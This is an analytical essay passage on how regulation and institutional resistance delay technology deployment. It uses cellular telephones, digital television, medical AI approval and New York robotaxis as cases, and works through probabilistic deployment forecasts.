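The older cases give little support to the view that no government will hold AI back while its rivals use it. Japan opened a cellular service in 1979, but the FCC took more than two more years to adopt the rules that allowed one in the United States. China had paid driverless taxis in 2022, and New York still has none. New York didn't follow Arizona's example either, even though both are in the same country and Waymo was ready to invest.

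Governments treat AI as a matter of national security, which they never did with cellular telephones, so the pressure to keep up could be much greater. But the same concern has led the United States to restrict AI. It limits chip exports to keep the chips from China, and it used its export powers against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Competition could even lead to an agreement to slow down, which would add a new institutional delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes proposals by people worried about AI safety to hold back Chinese development or make a deal with China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports some of each. He wants tighter chip controls and an agreement that would require safety tests before release and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI.

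Countries in which AI spreads quickly may also gain an advantage over their rivals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the country that spread a technology through its whole economy, whether or not that country had invented it. That gives governments a reason to remove obstacles, but the harm from keeping them may take decades to appear, so a governor who faces angry taxi drivers this year has little reason to act on it.

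### Could AI clear its own obstacles?

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, people who expect AI to remove the obstacles to its own deployment think very capable systems could adapt to each organisation and learn on the job. If they are right, the precedents are a poor guide to AI deployment.

Some of the old delays consisted largely of work that AI could do. Banks had a backlog of chip readers to certify, and utilities need months or years to calculate how a new data centre would affect the grid. AI could speed up both, and it already makes it cheaper to write software that connects two systems without a common standard.

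Other delays came from conflicting interests, which more work doesn't settle. A perfect technical study would probably not have ended the argument between Motorola and AT&T, because each company really cared about who would get the spectrum. AI can also lengthen a queue by making applications easier to write, as the FCC's lotteries did for cellular licences.

A state that refused much more capable AI would give up far more than one that refuses robotaxis, and that might be enough to overcome resistance. But a system that can do a person's whole job also gives that person a stronger reason to resist, as happened with robotaxis once they worked. Which effect is larger will depend on local politics, and nobody has yet tested this with systems that capable. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

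Software delivery is the strongest of the three reasons to give the precedents less weight, but it applies only to products that people may use without approval. AI should shorten the paperwork, but competition between countries has so far done little to speed up reluctant regulators.

### The three to five years for medical AI

Bengio and colleagues write that diagnostic AI systems that match human accuracy in research often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors. Their only cited source for this is *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?*, which the economists Goldfarb and Teodoridis wrote for the Brookings Institution in 2022.

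The article, which *Hospital News* reprinted, contains no estimate of three to five years. Goldfarb and Teodoridis write only that a new medical technology can take years to win approval. They measured hiring, using 1,840,784 job advertisements from 4,556 American hospitals. Only 1,479 of the advertisements, about one in 1,250, asked for AI skills, and they came from 126 hospitals. That is evidence that hospitals were slow to adopt AI. The three to five years may be a reasonable expert judgement, but the article doesn't measure how long any system waited between working and being used.

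Regulation is only one of four reasons Goldfarb and Teodoridis give for the slow adoption. The others are that doctors can't see how an algorithm reached its answer, that medical data is hard to collect and combine, and that doctors often decide whether to buy systems that might replace part of their work. They also allow that AI may have spread slowly because it was not yet useful enough, in which case institutions did not cause the delay.

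Approval itself can be fairly quick. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) describes three routes through the FDA, the American regulator:

- **510(k) clearance** is for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
- **De novo review** is for a new kind of device with low to moderate risk.
- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices.

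The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days and a de novo request within 150, not counting time the company spends answering questions. For products that qualify for either route, approval probably accounts for a year or less of the three to five years.

Gathering evidence takes longer. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviewed 8,532 registered trials of AI in medicine. It points out that a system can do well on old records without changing what doctors do, improving patients' health or justifying its cost. Only 184 of the trials, about 2 percent, tested systems that act with some independence.

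Radiology shows why hospitals need that evidence. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) cites an experiment in which 140 radiologists looked for 15 conditions on chest X-rays. Some did meaningfully worse with AI than without it, and neither their experience nor their familiarity with AI predicted who would benefit. A hospital therefore has to check how its own staff perform with a product instead of relying on its average accuracy, but most radiology departments lack the people and equipment to do this. Some of this waiting would be sensible even if no law required it.

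AI has spread much faster in tasks that carry little risk, even within one profession under the same liability law. PBS's *AI in health care could save lives and money but not yet* reports that the share of American doctors who used AI rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024, mostly for administrative and other low-risk work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent.

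Hospitals have adopted AI more slowly than individual doctors have. Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis (2025) found in *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* that 27 percent of American hospitals used AI for operations. Larger hospitals and those in cities were ahead, as they had been with electronic medical records.

Payment can hold up a product that regulators have already approved. American doctors had no dedicated billing code for the eye-disease program IDx-DR until January 2021, nearly three years after the FDA authorised it. A forecaster who watched only the FDA would have missed this institutional delay.

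The FDA is now loosening its rules for assistants whose recommendations a clinician can check independently, according to *AI as health care*, a review by the law firm Hogan Lovells. For products that stay under full regulation, *Beyond the Algorithm*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that the FDA's move towards supervising devices throughout their lives raises costs and favours large companies, which would then have less reason to want simpler rules. A forecast of three to five years for all medical AI would therefore have been much too slow for note-taking software, and may well be too optimistic for programs that diagnose patients on their own.

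## Putting institutional delay into an AI deployment forecast

A forecaster can predict a deployment date by estimating readiness and permission separately, then combining them. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares financial estimates for the US Congress, did something close to this for digital television in September 1999. The law required television stations to end their analogue broadcasts by 31 December 2006. The CBO judged that the country would probably miss that date, and full-power stations ended theirs on 12 June 2009, almost two and a half years late.

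### The condition behind the 2006 deadline

The FCC adopted a digital television standard in December 1996. The next year it gave about 1,600 stations a second channel each, so they could broadcast in both analog and digital until viewers had new equipment. Each station would then return one channel, and the government would auction some of the frequencies and give others to the police and fire services.

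The 1997 law that set the deadline also required the FCC to extend it in some places. Kruger (2003), in *Digital Television*, lists three grounds, any one of which was enough in a local market:

- A station affiliated with one of the four national networks was not yet broadcasting digitally.
- Shops did not generally stock converter boxes, which let an old set show digital broadcasts.
- At least 15 percent of households had neither a digital cable or satellite service nor a digital set or converter.

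According to GAO, analogue licences would end in December 2006 or when 85 percent of households could receive digital broadcasts, "whichever is later". The household test mattered most because it would decide the date, and anyone who quoted 2006 alone left it out.

RCR Wireless' *CBO Forecasts Digital TV Will Be Delayed* gives the CBO's reasons for expecting the 85 percent target to slip. Nobody knew how much digital programming there would be or who would carry it, and both depended partly on decisions the FCC had not made. Broadcasters also had "only weak incentives" to finish the transition. The CBO expected that, without a firm end date, they would keep both channels for as long as that was profitable.

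The evidence over the next few years supported this reasoning. In July 2003 stations were broadcasting digitally in markets with 99 percent of American households with televisions, but fewer than 1 percent of households could receive the signal. A digital monitor cost $1,000 to $3,500, and the tuner it needed cost another $500 or more. Kruger describes viewers waiting for programmes, studios waiting for viewers, and cable companies waiting for both.

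GAO's *Additional Federal Efforts Could Help Advance Digital Television Transition* (2002) explains why cable was important. More than two-thirds of Americans got their television by cable. A cable household without a digital receiver counted toward the 85 percent only if its cable company carried a digital channel from every local station that had one. Cable companies didn't want to use scarce capacity to show the same programmes twice. Without their help, the country could reach 85 percent only if millions of cable subscribers bought equipment to receive digital broadcasts over the air, even though they watched television by cable. In GAO's survey, 40 percent of people had never heard of the transition.

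The television makers' trade association read the CBO report as a conditional forecast. According to Widescreen Review's *CEMA Urges FCC To Issue Strong Must-Carry Rule* (1999), the association thought the country could finish the switch to digital television by 2006 only if the FCC made cable companies carry the digital channels. The association wanted that rule, so its reading is not neutral. In January 2001 the FCC declined to make cable companies carry both the analog and digital versions of a station. It did require digital tuners in new televisions, but gave makers of smaller sets until July 2007, six months after the deadline.

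Congress finally dropped the household condition. A law signed in February 2006 set a firm date of 17 February 2009 and provided up to $1.5 billion to help people buy converter boxes (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Even that date slipped by four months, to 12 June 2009. President Obama (2009), in his *Statement on the Transition to Digital Television Programming*, said that millions of Americans would otherwise have been "left in the dark". The Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* counts 971 stations that stopped analogue broadcasts on 12 June and about 790 that had already done so. Sewall's *The Switch from Analog to Digital TV* (2009) reports that 97.5 percent of households were ready in the week before the switch.

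The CBO's method is worth copying because the CBO looked for the condition that would be met last and asked whether the people who controlled it had any reason to hurry. Its answer was less useful to planners, because it called a 2006 finish "unlikely" without giving a probability or saying when police departments would get their new frequencies. The delay was also only partly institutional, since cheaper tuners would have brought in viewers sooner under any rules.

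### How accurate technology forecasts have been

One correct forecast is weak evidence that anyone can predict such delays, especially when a writer picks it because it was correct. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that people who trust long-range forecasts list a few successes, while people who distrust them list a few failures. Several researchers have tried to avoid this problem by checking whole collections of old forecasts.

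Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined predictions that Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists did no better in their own subjects than other people. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Deployment falls between a technology and its effects, so it is probably harder to forecast than readiness.

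Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected in 1967 to arrive by 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, far more than in any other field. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI software, though one book isn't enough to show that computing is always easier to predict.

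*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a further study commissioned by Muehlhauser, analysed 423 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Even with that margin, only 47 of the 128 technology forecasts (37 percent) succeeded. Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21 percent of the time.

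Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 49 percent of the time, and those that relied on expert opinion succeeded 17 percent of the time. The comparison is not clear-cut, because nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report and about half of the trend forecasts concerned the growth of cities. Muehlhauser also finds the estimate for random guessing unconvincing, because it assumes that an event could fall anywhere in a 59-year window, and a narrower window would raise the estimated success rate. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) had earlier tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked significantly affected accuracy.

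Mullins concluded that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but that result covers only 236 of the 423 forecasts, because nobody can calculate a timing error for an event that hasn't happened. Leaving out those events hides the most overoptimistic forecasts. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not, and it has no timing error because they still aren't.

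None of these studies separates the misses that institutions caused from those that engineers caused. The 2023 survey of AI researchers doesn't measure institutional delay either, because it told people to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Its median date is 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, and both questions carried that instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares the two dates and treats the later one as including economic deployment, but the 69-year gap mostly reflects how differently people answer when asked about occupations instead of tasks.

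A forecaster has to estimate institutional delay from records of how long particular processes took. Given the accuracy studies, the range should be wide, and a measured duration is probably a better starting point than an expert's impression.

### The later date or the sum

If a company can seek permission while its engineers are still working, deployment comes at the later of the two dates:

deployment = max(readiness, permission)

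If it can apply only with a finished product, the times add:

deployment = readiness + permission

Many real cases fall between the two, and one formula covers them all:

deployment = max(readiness, start of application + permission)

Suppose a system will be ready in 12 months, and approval takes 6. A company that applies today can launch in month 12. If it applies in month 8, it launches in month 14, and if it waits until the system is finished, it launches in month 18. Only the application date differs, so a forecaster needs to know when a company can apply as well as how long the regulator takes. Rollout, such as training staff, adds more time in each case.

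A product that needs several permissions can't be deployed until the last one arrives. If each of three permits independently has an 80 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all three do is 0.8³, or 51 percent.

When AI models change every few months, the second formula can apply instead of the first. If a regulator reviews each version as a new product, and only once it is finished, a six-month review means the newest version on sale is always at least six months old. A company that finishes a new version every three months would always be selling one that is two versions behind its latest.

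### A system that is ready in twelve months

Suppose an AI system will be ready in exactly 12 months and needs a permit. The forecaster assigns a probability of 0.60 to the permit taking 6 months, 0.25 to 18 months, and 0.15 to 48 months. The table gives the month of deployment in each case.

| Permit takes | Chance | Applies now, ready in 12 months | Applies when ready, in 12 months | Applies now, ready in 3 months |
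|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.60 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 18 months | 0.25 | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| 48 months | 0.15 | 48 | 60 | 48 |
| **Mean** | | **18.9** | **27.3** | **15.3** |
| **Median** | | **12** | **18** | **6** |

The first mean is 0.60 × 12 + 0.25 × 18 + 0.15 × 48 = 18.9 months. The median is 12 months, the same as if the permit caused no delay, so reporting only the median would hide the 40 percent chance of a delay.

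The permit adds an average of 6.9 months to the 12 that the engineers need. The 48-month case accounts for 5.4 of those 6.9 months, even though it is the least likely. The chance of a very long wait therefore matters more to the forecast than whether an ordinary permit takes five months or seven.

Averaging the permit times first is also a mistake. Their mean is 15.3 months, which is later than month 12, when the engineers finish, so this method gives a forecast of 15.3 months. That is 3.6 months too early. A quick permit can't make up for a slow one, because even when the permit takes 6 months, the company still has to wait for its engineers until month 12.

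Probabilities for a few specific dates are more useful to most readers than either average. In this example, the chance of deployment is 60 percent by month 12 and 85 percent by month 18, and there is a 15 percent chance that it takes four years.

**Faster engineering.** Now suppose better AI tools cut engineering time from 12 months to 3. Mean deployment time falls by only 3.6 months, from 18.9 to 15.3, and all of that gain comes from the case with the quick permit. The chance that the permit is the binding constraint rises from 0.40 to 1, and the average institutional delay rises from 6.9 months to 12.3, even though permits take no longer than before.

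When the company can apply for the permit only after it finishes engineering, faster engineering brings deployment forward by the full nine months saved, to an average of 18.3 months. But the permit's share of the total rises from 56 percent to 84 percent. In both cases, the faster AI improves, the more a deployment forecast depends on institutional delay.

The calculation assumes that the permit takes as long as before. A regulator might move faster for a more capable system, or the system might attract new opponents, as robotaxis did once they worked. A forecaster who expects either effect should change the probabilities.

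**Place, user and use.** Suppose the forecaster puts the chance that the system needs a permit at 0.3. The mean start time becomes 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 18.9 = 14.1 months. That figure is reasonable if the uncertainty is about whether one product legally needs a permit. It is misleading if 30 percent of uses need a permit and 70 percent don't, because the unregulated uses start in month 12 and the regulated ones in month 18.9 on average.

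The question "When will AI be used in medicine?" is misleading because note-taking software and programs that diagnose patients on their own face different rules. The permits that apply depend on the place, the user and the use, so a forecast has to name all three. Muehlhauser gives a similar example of a vague forecast. In 1964 a panel predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be right or wrong depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

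### When will New York City have robotaxis?

A precise version of this question is "When will a member of the public be able to pay for a ride in New York City with nobody in the driver's seat?" State law still requires a human driver, and Waymo's test permit has expired.

The estimate starts in December 2026 and rests on three assumptions:

- **Preparation.** Waymo needs six months of driving with employees at the wheel, then six months of driverless testing before it opens. The total matches the year it took in Denver.
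- **Overlap.** Waymo can do the supervised driving while legislators are still arguing, if it gets a new test permit. It can't begin driverless testing until the law changes and the state has written its rules.
- **The law.** The chances in the table below are judgements, since too few states have been through this to give a reliable average.

The service therefore opens after max(6, months until the law and rules are ready) + 6 months. The formula takes a maximum because the first six months of work can overlap with the politics, then adds six because the remaining work can't start until the law and rules are ready.

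| Law and rules ready | Chance | Service opens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 0.20 | December 2028 |
| June 2030 | 0.35 | December 2030 |
| June 2033 | 0.25 | December 2033 |
| Not before 2037 | 0.20 | After 2036, or never |

The chance for 2028 is low because the governor's 2026 plan failed even though it left out New York City. The middle dates allow time for Boston, Chicago or Washington to decide first and for Waymo to build enough cars to serve New York without taking them from other cities. The last row is there because obstacles like these can persist. The federal cap on cars without steering wheels is still in place nine years after the House voted to raise it.

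The median launch date is December 2030, with a 20 percent chance of a service by the end of 2028 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2033. The forecast has no mean because it includes the possibility that the service never launches, which can't be expressed as a number of months. Leaving out that row to calculate a mean would repeat the mistake of ignoring technologies that haven't arrived, such as flying cars.

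If New York had Arizona's rules today, Waymo could open in December 2027 under the same assumptions, so New York's law adds about three years at the median. With the roughly one year of institutional delay so far, the total would be about four years. That is at the low end of the range for American cellular telephones, which also faced organised opponents.

The estimate hardly depends on how good Waymo's cars are. If Manhattan traffic and winter weather extended the supervised driving from six months to 24, the opening would move from December 2028 to June 2029 and the other dates would stay the same. If the cars needed no more supervised driving, no date would change.

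### Signs that should change the estimate

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that planners decide in advance which observable events will make them revise a forecast. For New York, these would be the most informative:

- **A new proposal from the governor.** If one appeared in early 2027 and included the city, the chance for June 2028 might rise from 0.20 to 0.55. The median would then move forward two years, to December 2028.
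- **An agreement with drivers.** The bill in Washington, DC, ties robotaxis to ride-hailing drivers' right to organise. If the unions accepted a similar bargain there, New York's legislators would have a model to copy, and the dates in 2028 and 2030 would both become more likely.
- **The test permit.** If the state refuses to renew it, Waymo can't prepare while it waits. The supervised driving then comes after the law changes, and every opening date in the table moves back by six months.
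- **The bill to ban robotaxis.** If it became law, reasonable chances for the four rows might be 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The median would move to December 2033.
- **A serious crash.** A death in another city might affect one company, as Cruise's accident mostly did in California, or it might give New York's legislators a reason to refuse them all. The response of officials in the first few weeks would be better evidence than the crash itself.

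News about the technology should change the forecast much less. A Waymo announcement of a better driving system or its hundred-millionth ride would be evidence about readiness, but readiness isn't what is delaying deployment in New York. An independent safety study that legislators had asked for could matter more, because it might change votes.

A forecaster can't learn much from being right or wrong about one city. But the same method gives dated probabilities for Boston, Chicago, Washington and Minneapolis, and for other uses of AI that need permission. After a few dozen forecasts, events given a 20 percent chance should have happened about one time in five. If they happened half the time, the forecaster was overestimating how long institutions can delay deployment.
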